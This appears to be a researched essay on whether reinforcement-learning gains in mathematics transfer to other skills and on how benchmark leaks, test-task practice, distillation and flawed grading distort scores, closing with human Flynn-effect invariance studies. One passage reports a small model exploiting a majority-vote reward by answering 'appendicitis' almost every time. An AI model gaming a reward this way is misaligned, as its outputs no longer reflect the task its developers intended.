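Suppose a model attempts the same problem eight times and gets it right twice. A checking program gives the two correct attempts a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with that average. It makes the tokens of the correct attempts, which scored 0.75 above the average, more probable, and the tokens of the wrong ones, which scored 0.25 below it, less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

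Programs can check some requirements in writing tasks as well as in mathematics and code. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a model whose developers also rewarded it for writing text that met such requirements.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts, which may include checking a calculation or trying another method after the first one fails. These habits could also help with programming or with a legal argument. But a reward of 0 or 1 contains no facts, so a model that has never read about a drug's side effects won't learn them by solving mathematics problems or checking its work. *The RL Training Recipe*, from the newsletter Machine Learning at Scale, describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which reinforcement learning extended to new contexts only if pretraining had included at least a little material from them.

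### Eighteen models before and after

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 openly available models trained with reinforcement learning with the versions they were trained from. They chose models with public training data, so they knew which subjects the reinforcement learning had covered. They tested each pair on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which included medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables.

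On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. The trained subjects did better in 13 of the 18 pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that the gains do not extend to arbitrary new domains, although mathematics and code seem to help each other.

Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B had one of the largest drops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 46.4% to 79.8%, but its score fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, which tests whether a model can tell if a table supports a statement. Hu and colleagues do not explain the drop. Lost ability is probably not the cause, because guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. The grader may have been unable to read most of the model's answers. If at least half of the answers it could read were right, it could read no more than about 14% of all the answers.

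Results from another test also suggest a formatting problem. T145's *Adding Evaluation Results*, on Hugging Face, lists the model's score on the hardest problems from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, as exactly 0%. A model that solves 80% of MATH-500 should solve at least some of them. Another user, grimjim, suspected that training had fixed the model's output format too rigidly. Some of the sample answers published by Skywork, the model's developer, end with a boxed number and others with a full sentence.

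Incorrectly formatted answers therefore probably explain most of the TabFact drop, but the model may also have lost some ability. T145 lists scores close to guessing on two multiple-choice tests, GPQA and MuSR, which the leaderboard grades without a written answer. Those tests may also disadvantage a model trained to reason before it answers. Someone would have to regrade the original TabFact answers to settle the question. The model's results can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Skywork also gave it further pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

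Answer format can also inflate measured gains. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 4.3% on TabFact before reinforcement learning and 64.7% afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter version went from 0.5% to 76.8% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Both starting scores are implausibly low as measures of what the models could do.

Such cases have a large effect on the averages. In four of the 18 pairs, including Skywork's and the two Qwen coders, scores outside the trained subjects rose or fell by more than 20 points. Without those four, the average change is −0.5 points in the trained subjects and −0.3 in the others, so the contrast disappears.

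### Training on one subject at a time

The controlled runs in *Breaking Barriers* avoid differences between developers. Hu and colleagues started each run from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and trained it on 40,000 problems from a single subject area, using the same algorithm and settings. The changes below are in percentage points and are simple averages of the published benchmark scores.

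| Training problems | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Training on mathematics improved results on code, but not the other way round. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when it trained models to pick the best of several candidate answers. The paper suggests that code gives a weaker training signal because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Hu and colleagues' code run produced only a small average gain, but the score rose by 14.1 points on one programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, and fell by 12.2 on another, HumanEval.

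Hu and colleagues report that their mathematics training run lowered scores outside mathematics by 1.8 points. They weight each benchmark by its number of problems, but a plain average of the same 12 benchmarks shows a gain of 0.5 points. Much of the reported loss comes from FinBench, a finance test on which the model's score fell by 7.3 points, while no other score fell by more than 2.8.

The gap between mathematics and the other subjects grew with longer training. After 100 steps, the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 points in mathematics and lost 1.5 elsewhere. A different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so a loss outside mathematics isn't inevitable.

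The scores also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The main mathematics run lasted one pass through the data and reached 87.1% on MATH-500. The one-pass checkpoint of the longer run, apparently trained in the same way, is listed at 72.6%. This 14.5-point difference is several times larger than the average effects in the table.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarities in reasoning. They had one language model solve 1,470 benchmark problems and another label each step of the solutions, for example as planning or checking. The mix of steps was more similar between mathematics and code than between either and the knowledge tasks. This fits the results of the mathematics run but doesn't explain why knowledge training raised scores on mathematics and lowered them on knowledge tests.

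### Imitating solutions or finding them

Whether gains in mathematics carry over to other skills may depend as much on the training method as on the subject. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains. Gains carried over more consistently in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained to imitate written solutions.

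To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised training, the model imitated correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. Selected scores, in per cent, follow.

| Benchmark | Base | Supervised | Reinforcement |
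|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics scores, but supervised training lowered programming and instruction-following scores while reinforcement learning raised them. Some of the supervised losses may again be due to format. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so even a model that guessed would score far above 2.3%.

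Huan and colleagues also looked at how each method changed the model's word choice. When they asked for a resignation email, 14 tokens in the reinforcement-trained model's reply ranked differently in the base model's list of likely next tokens, compared with 158 in the supervised model's reply. Those 158 included several instances of "Wait", which is useful in a long calculation but not in an email.

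A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it generated itself. The advantage appeared even when the training signal was supervised. Reinforcement learning is normally on-policy, but distillation that trains a model to imitate another model's solutions is not.

### Training on many subjects at once

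Developers of leading models train on many kinds of task, so runs on a single subject are only a partial guide to their results. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied both the prompts and the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer. For questions from many subjects, mostly scientific ones, a small model compared the answer with a reference. For ordinary conversation, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response.

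| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's response to a reference response in open-ended conversations, after adjusting for length. Training on problems with checkable answers raised this score, but preference training on conversations raised it much more. General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3%, so broader checkable training didn't replace training on conversations.

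The conversation run is also a control for the other results. It raised the average on four mathematics benchmarks by 7.3 points and the score on HumanEval, a code benchmark, by 23.8 points. Mathematics training raised them by 7.4 and 24.4 points. Most of the improvement in code after mathematics training therefore probably comes from something both kinds of training provide, not from mathematics in particular.

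What carries over could be better reasoning or just better elicitation. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training reduced reasoning errors on MATH-500 from 26.6% to 19.6% of all answers. Correctly reasoned answers in the wrong format fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%, so format explains little of the gain. But they report no similar breakdown for HumanEval, where the gain was three times as large.

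Elicitation can greatly affect scores, even on MATH-500. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a starting score of 13% for a Qwen3-4B model, while Yin and colleagues got 71.6% from Qwen3-4B-Base. Supervised training on finding counterexamples to theorems raised the model's score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. The paper attributes the improvement to transfer, but because the starting score was so low, much of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers in a form the grader accepts.

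### The transfer ratio

Experiments of different sizes are easier to compare when the gain on an untrained skill is expressed as a fraction of the gain on the trained one:

**transfer ratio = gain on the untrained skill / gain on the trained skill**

A ratio of 1 means both skills improved by the same number of points, and a negative ratio means the untrained skill got worse while the trained one improved. The ratios below divide by the average gain in mathematics.

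| Training on mathematics | Gain in mathematics | Untrained skill | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, reinforcement | 2.9 | Code | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, reinforcement | 2.9 | Knowledge | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Huan and colleagues, reinforcement | 26.2 | Code | 10.9 | 0.4 |
| Huan and colleagues, reinforcement | 26.2 | Science and medicine | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| Huan and colleagues, supervised | 22.1 | Code | −7.8 | −0.4 |
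| Huan and colleagues, supervised | 22.1 | Science and medicine | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Yin and colleagues, reinforcement | 7.4 | Code | 20.7 | 2.8 |
| Yin and colleagues, reinforcement | 7.4 | Science | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The base model's code scores had more room to rise, and conversation training raised them too, so the ratio of 2.8 doesn't show that mathematics training teaches programming better than it teaches mathematics. Such a ratio is also unreliable when the gain in the trained skill is small, because a small error in measuring that gain can change the ratio greatly.

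Huan and colleagues use a similar measure, the Transferability Index, but divide each gain by the starting score before averaging. This gives tests with very low starting scores much more weight. On ACPBench, a planning test, the reinforcement-trained model rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, which counts as a gain of 511%. The published index for ACPBench's group of tests is 79.6%, but it would be about 15% without ACPBench. The two supervised models also reached nearly 70% on ACPBench, so the base model may have failed mainly because of how it formatted its answers.

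A forecaster can use the slope of a regression across older models as an expected transfer ratio. *Breaking Barriers* allows a direct comparison because it includes results for 12 starting models. Across these models, the average mathematics score correlates at 0.79 with the average code score and at 0.53 with the average knowledge score. The regression slopes are 0.39 for code and 0.43 for knowledge, so a model that scores one point higher in mathematics would be expected to score about 0.4 points higher in each of the other two areas.

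The controlled mathematics run gained 2.9 points in mathematics, so the regressions predict gains of 1.1 points in code and 1.3 in knowledge. Code actually rose by 1.8 points, somewhat more than predicted, while knowledge fell by 1.4. Even without FinBench, the predicted gain in knowledge is 1.4 points and the actual change is close to zero.

This fits the earlier constructed example, in which new training raised reasoning much more than knowledge. But the slopes are estimated from only 12 models, so their 95% intervals are wide, from 0.18 to 0.60 for code and from −0.05 to 0.92 for knowledge. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B averaged 5% on the knowledge tests, probably because of its answer format, and removing it lowers the knowledge slope to 0.26. The observed ratios are also uncertain, since they come from a single run of one small model that had already learned to reason by distillation.

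## Benchmark-targeted training and distillation

Developers know which benchmarks people will use to compare their models, and they can raise scores on those tests without improving the underlying skill much. A factor estimated from such scores mixes ability with test preparation. Experiments on transfer do not separate the two, because they treat a higher score in the trained subject as a gain in skill.

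### Four routes to a higher score

Test questions can leak into the training data. The mathematics test in the earlier invented table had an intercept of 20 and a loading of 20. Suppose 30% of its questions leak, and every model memorises those answers and does as well as before on the rest. The intercept becomes 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 and the loading becomes 0.7 × 20 = 14. A model with an ability of 1 rises from 40% to 58%, and one with an ability of 3 rises from 80% to 86%. If only some developers' models saw the questions, those models get higher residuals than the others.

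Developers can also train a model on the same kind of task without using any test questions, for instance on multiple-choice questions from other exams. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and do not consider it malpractice. If this training teaches only the format, it raises the intercept of every benchmark in that format. If some developers do much more of it than others, the residuals on those benchmarks correlate, and factor analysis may find a separate "multiple-choice" factor. The training can also teach the subject itself, which raises ability.

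Developers can also train several versions of a model and release the one with the best benchmark results. Suppose ten versions have equal ability, but their scores on a benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 2 points because of the particular questions it contains. The best of the ten will score about 3.1 points above their average. The benchmark's intercept and loading stay the same, but the developer has selected a version with a large positive residual. On new questions, its advantage would disappear on average. If half the variance in the versions' scores came from real differences in ability, about half of the 3.1 points would remain.

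Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining text by extensively comparing them on benchmarks. Choosing a mixture this way may favour text that resembles the tests, so it can also give the model practice on the tested tasks.

In distillation, a student model is trained to copy the answers of a stronger teacher model. If this makes the student better at everything, its ability rises and the old intercepts and loadings still apply. If the answers cover only some subjects, the abilities used in those subjects rise more than others, and the correlations between abilities change. If the student learns only the teacher's tone and layout, the intercepts rise on tests that reward that style.

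*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats deliberate training on benchmark data as vote manipulation, where each benchmark supplies one ranking of the models. The developer chooses which benchmarks to train on and how much to train on each. For methods that combine rankings, the paper assumes that moving up on one benchmark never lowers a model's overall place. A first component with only positive weights behaves similarly, because a higher score on any benchmark raises the model's estimated general ability.

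### Searching for leaks and task practice

Developers can search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a check can find copied or paraphrased problems, but a large set of new problems in the same format would pass it. Outsiders can't run the check without the training data, and most developers publish no figures on the overlap, as Andy Zhang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*.

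Release dates offer indirect evidence of contamination. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset came out before the developer collected the model's training data, so the model could have trained on it. They compared each model with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Models beat this baseline significantly more often in those 136 pairs than in the rest.

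Li and Flanigan found no relation between a dataset's year and the accuracy of conventional models fine-tuned for the task (R² = 0.001), which suggests that newer datasets are not simply harder. They also found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did better than text-davinci-001 on datasets from before 2021 and worse on later ones. A general improvement from instruction tuning would not explain that split. They describe date comparisons as good at catching contamination but prone to false alarms, because other things also change over time.

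For Spider, a dataset of questions that a model must turn into database queries, they counted how often each model reproduced the reference query exactly. This count correlated at 0.88 with accuracy. They consider this strong evidence of contamination, but a more capable model would also write the exact reference query more often without having seen it.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

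Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much task practice contributes to apparent progress. They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, trained before or after November 2023. They chose that date because that is when developers began reporting practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

They estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens used about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted the following equation to each benchmark.

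**accuracy = chance level + slope × max(0, log compute − threshold) + θ × new**

The variable "new" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The equation predicts that, below the threshold, older models score no better than guessing and newer models score θ higher.

To remove differences in preparation, they gave every model the same task practice and fitted the equation again. The models practiced on about 100,000 questions from other exams for the multiple-choice tests, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The table also includes ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In the "likelihood" format, the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options.

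| Benchmark and format | Newer models' lead before practice | Lead after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | About 7 points | Not significant |
| MMLU, likelihood | Not significant | Not tested |
| GSM8K | About 19 points | Not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, likelihood | Not significant | Not tested |
| ARC and HellaSwag, multiple choice | About as large as on MMLU | Not significant |

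If compute is used as a proxy for ability, θ is a difference in intercepts, so scalar invariance fails between the older and newer models. A model fitted on the older models to predict likelihood-format ARC scores from ordinary MMLU scores would give predictions that are too high for the newer ones, because at the same compute their MMLU scores are 7 points higher but their ARC scores are about the same.

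Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the newer models' lead. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the practice data for a single pass and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had. Training both groups further on practice data removed that lead as well.

The MMLU result is good evidence that the newer models were better prepared for the format rather than more knowledgeable. The practice questions came from other exams, and changing the format removed the lead without further training. Leaked MMLU questions are also an unlikely explanation, because rewriting ARC and HellaSwag as multiple-choice tests produced the same kind of lead.

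The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. A model that trains three times on 600,000 mathematics problems may learn mathematics as well as the form of the test. The older models caught up, possibly by learning something the newer ones had already learnt. In that case the newer models' lead was a real difference in ability, although a little extra training could remove it.

Practice also changed individual models' rankings, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K (maximum 21) and 4.8 places on MMLU (maximum 16). Zheng and Yang found stable rankings across model families when they removed questions from the benchmarks, but removing questions doesn't remove the effect of any practice common to all of them.

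Scores also became easier to predict from compute after practice. Before practice, older models trained with less than about 10²² operations did no better than chance on MMLU, so their scores could not be used to compare their abilities. After 64,000 practice examples, that threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The share of variation in MMLU scores explained by a straight line in log compute rose from 63% to 95%.

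### Equal practice and the rank of the score matrix

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method from individual benchmarks to the correlations between them. They tested 61 base and instruction-tuned models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning each model separately on each benchmark's training set, for a total of 1,464 fine-tuned models.

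Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 afterwards. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ranked an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order before practice and 88% afterwards. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

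| Measure | As released | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Kendall's tau, all benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's tau, two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| First component's share, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Second component's share, all models | 13% | 7% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the score matrix after equal practice as essentially rank one (in a rank-one matrix, each entry is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark). They suggest that the other components in ordinary scores, which earlier researchers interpreted as separate abilities, may reflect exposure to particular tasks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found two main dimensions in a public matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, scored without equal practice. It cautions that this describes the current data and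 that later models may add a third. Because it used different models and benchmarks, it can't show whether equal practice would have removed the second dimension.

Fine-tuning might create agreement by making the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured the models' perplexity, or how poorly they predict text, on documents written after their release. Base models' perplexity before fine-tuning agreed well with their benchmark rankings afterwards (mean tau 0.78). The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (0.51), which fits the earlier finding that instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

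The choice of models and benchmarks probably also strengthens the general factor. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component rises with pretraining compute. Once fine-tuning has removed other differences, most of the remaining variation may come from differences in size. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks because of fine-tuning anomalies, such as more than 20% of models failing to improve. Skills that are hard to teach by fine-tuning may therefore be missing from the results.

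Zhang and colleagues call a model's score after practice its "potential" and recommend ordinary scores for judging whether a model is ready to use. For a forecaster choosing between the two, potential is the better predictor if users will fine-tune the model for their task. If they will use it as released, its current preparation is part of what they get, and removing that preparation's effect from the score could make the forecast worse. Commercial developers often don't let outsiders fine-tune their leading models, so outsiders can't measure those models' potential.

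### Reinforcement learning without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) instead trained models on the test questions with reinforcement learning, without using the answers. They first trained each model on one example with a known answer to teach it the format. The model then attempted each test question 32 times, and the training algorithm rewarded the most common final answer.

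Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 13 of 32 attempts and its other attempts are spread over many different wrong answers. Training reinforces the most common answer, so the score on that question can rise from about 40% towards 100%. If the most common answer is wrong, the model makes that mistake more often. The method adds no outside knowledge after the first example, so its gains are closer to elicitation than the gains from training on 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions.

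Across models from several families, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

They then compared Qwen2.5-Math base models with versions that other researchers had trained for reasoning using reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. At 7 billion parameters, the trained versions led the base model by an average of 27 points in published results. The alignment procedure removed almost all of that lead. The result was similar for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

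| Llama-3.2-3B version | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, aligned | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Reinforcement-trained | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Difference | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The base Llama model's 0.6% supports this conclusion, since a model that reaches 40.5% after so little outside help must already have had most of the necessary ability. But the published scores came from the original papers, which used different test conditions, and the reinforcement-trained model scored lower after alignment than in its own paper, so part of the narrowing may come from the change in conditions. The new tests also limited answers to 3,072 tokens or fewer, which could hold back models that reason at length.

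The same procedure raised scores on a test of clinical diagnosis. Google's Gemma-3-1B went from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B went from 69.4% to 86%. The example with a known answer was essential here. Without it, a small Qwen model learnt to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because consistent answers were enough to earn the reward. Majority voting also works poorly for programming, since two correct programs rarely have the same text.

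If this explanation applies to much larger models, some of the jump in scores after the shift to reasoning models came from a change in intercepts on mathematics tests. But Wang and Heckel compared base and reasoning-trained models with at most 7 billion parameters, so their results can't show how much of the gain in the leading reasoning models comes from familiarity.

### Distilled models

Distillation became popular among developers of open models in 2023, when they began fine-tuning models such as LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation improved style, persona and adherence to instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid human raters had difficulty seeing the remaining gap between the imitation models and ChatGPT. Forecasts of the imitation models' coding scores based on human ratings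 would therefore have been too high.

Data from Li and Flanigan suggest that imitation helped most on tasks that the copied answers covered. They examined Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on the outputs of OpenAI models, and counted examples of 16 tasks in the fine-tuning data. In the five cases with more than one example, scores rose above LLaMA's by an average of 10.0 points. In the 18 cases with no examples, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points, with declines in 14 of them. No scores fell in the eight other cases, where the count is unclear. No task had more than 33 examples, so even light coverage may have been enough to teach the format.

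Later student models were trained on whole chains of reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on solutions written by R1, and these R1-Distill models are the main exception in Wang and Heckel's results because they kept a consistent lead over the base models after alignment, at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Wang and Heckel suggest that distillation from a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself. The limit on answer length makes this result more convincing, because R1-Distill models tend to write long solutions, so the limit would probably lower their scores more than those of the base models.

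One of the tests was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released the distilled models. Their original training data could not have included copies of its questions. But all the tests were in mathematics, so the lead doesn't show that the student models also improved in other subjects.

Huan and colleagues used supervised training to teach a model to imitate a larger model's mathematics solutions, then tested it in other areas too. The model improved in science as well as mathematics but got worse at programming and following instructions. A regression that predicted all these scores would rise with mathematics would have been correct only for science.

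A researcher can test how much a student model has merely copied by comparing it with its teacher on a public benchmark and on newly written questions. Suppose the teacher scores 80% on the benchmark and 70% on the new questions, while the student scores 76% and 50%. The new questions are harder for both models, but the gap between them grows from 4 points to 20, which would suggest that the student's benchmark score overstates its ability. If the student scored 66% on the new questions, the gap would still be 4 points, and copying public answers would be an unlikely explanation for its performance.

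### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Leaks and faulty grading can together keep a score from reflecting the skill it is supposed to measure. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from 12 open-source projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. The highest score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

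OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

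The 59.4% is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem but failed all 82 would score 83.6%, only slightly above the record at the time. Near that ceiling, better coding can hardly raise the score, so the benchmark's loading on coding ability falls towards zero. A curve that runs up to 100% would also underestimate such a model's ability, because it counts the 82 faulty problems as ones a stronger model could solve.

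Some models could get past the ceiling by remembering the answers. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems (6.2% of the benchmark) that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned the parameter and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

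OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over as many as 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. The results show that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish the share of problems they had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect from their scores.

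Scores on the benchmark have also changed for a reason unrelated to training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", records a major upgrade on 12 February 2026 to the tools, computing environment and token limits used in its tests, after which models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI re-ran key models and by default shows only results from the new version, because comparing scores across versions would make better test conditions look like better models. Its tests block internet access and remove each project's later history so that models can't look up the fix, but a model could still remember it from training.

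OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning method found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But a later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A model that can't pass any of those tasks can't score above about 70%, however good it is at coding.

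## Flynn-effect and coaching gains in human test scores

Psychologists have long had to decide whether rising test scores mean rising ability. Intelligence test scores rose in many countries over the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Coaching and repeated testing also raise scores. Because human samples are far larger than any collection of AI models, researchers have been able to check in some detail whether these gains reflect a rise in the general factor.

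### A century of rising scores

Test publishers scale IQ so that a reference sample, tested when the test is new, averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15. A later sample that averages 106 on the same test has gained 6 points. Flynn looked at people who had taken two tests with reference samples from different years. They tended to score higher against the older sample. In 1984 he used the size of the difference to estimate that Americans had gained 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points a decade. In 1987 he reported gains in 14 countries.

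*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples, totaling almost 4 million people from 31 countries. Full-scale IQ, which averages several kinds of test, rose by about 2.8 points a decade from 1909 to 2013. Scores on fluid tests, which require reasoning but almost no prior knowledge, rose by 4.1 points a decade, while scores on crystallized tests, which measure knowledge such as vocabulary, rose by 2.1. The rate of increase varied a great deal over time.

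| Fluid tests | Points per decade | Crystallized tests | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 9.3 | 1912–1937 | 2.6 |
| 1935–1938 | 5.8 | 1937–1948 | 0.4 |
| 1938–1952 | 2.0 | 1948–1962 | 3.6 |
| 1952–1985 | 4.3 | 1962–1987 | 3.0 |
| 1985–2013 | 2.2 | 1987–2011 | 0.4 |

The ratio of crystallized to fluid gains also fell. In the decades before the mid-1980s, crystallized scores rose by about 0.7 points for every point on fluid tests. Had that ratio held, crystallized scores would later have risen by about 1.5 points a decade, nearly four times the actual gain.

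Gains can differ even more between subtests of a single test. Flynn later estimated that American children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on the Wechsler scale's Similarities subtest, which asks what two things have in common, but only about 2 points on Arithmetic.

In some countries the rise has stopped or reversed. Teasdale and Owen (2008) studied Danish draftees, whose scores had climbed through the 1960s and 1970s and levelled off by the 1990s. Between 1998 and 2003–04, scores fell on all four parts of the draft test, which cover logical, verbal, numerical and spatial reasoning. A flat or falling total alone could have hidden opposite trends in the separate parts.

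The evidence for a general slowdown is mixed. Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Trahan and colleagues that put the rise at 2.93 points a decade and found no sign of slowing. In four German-speaking samples totaling 1,223 people, scores on Raven's matrices, a fluid test, stagnated between 2001 and 2011 and then rose again by 2024. Scores on a wider set of German-language tests changed erratically from 1996 to 2018, with gains in knowledge but not in every ability. For most of the twentieth century, by contrast, scores rose most on fluid tests.

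### Invariance between cohorts

A rise in the average score doesn't show which ability improved, or whether any did. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) compared earlier and later cohorts in five data sets: Dutch adults (1967 and 1999), Dutch secondary-school students (1984 and 1995), Dutch children (1982 and 1993), Estonian schoolchildren (the 1930s and 1990s) and Danish draftees (1988 and 1998).

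Each data set went through the usual sequence of invariance tests. Scalar invariance failed because the intercepts of some but not all subtests differed between the cohorts. The bias was uniform, meaning it was the same size at every level of ability.

When an intercept test fails, the gain is not wholly a gain in the common factor. Suppose two subtests both have a loading of 0.8 on a single factor, and a later cohort scores 2 points higher on one and 10 points higher on the other. A rise in the common ability would add the same amount to both subtests (a 5-point rise would add 4 points to each), so at least one intercept must have changed.

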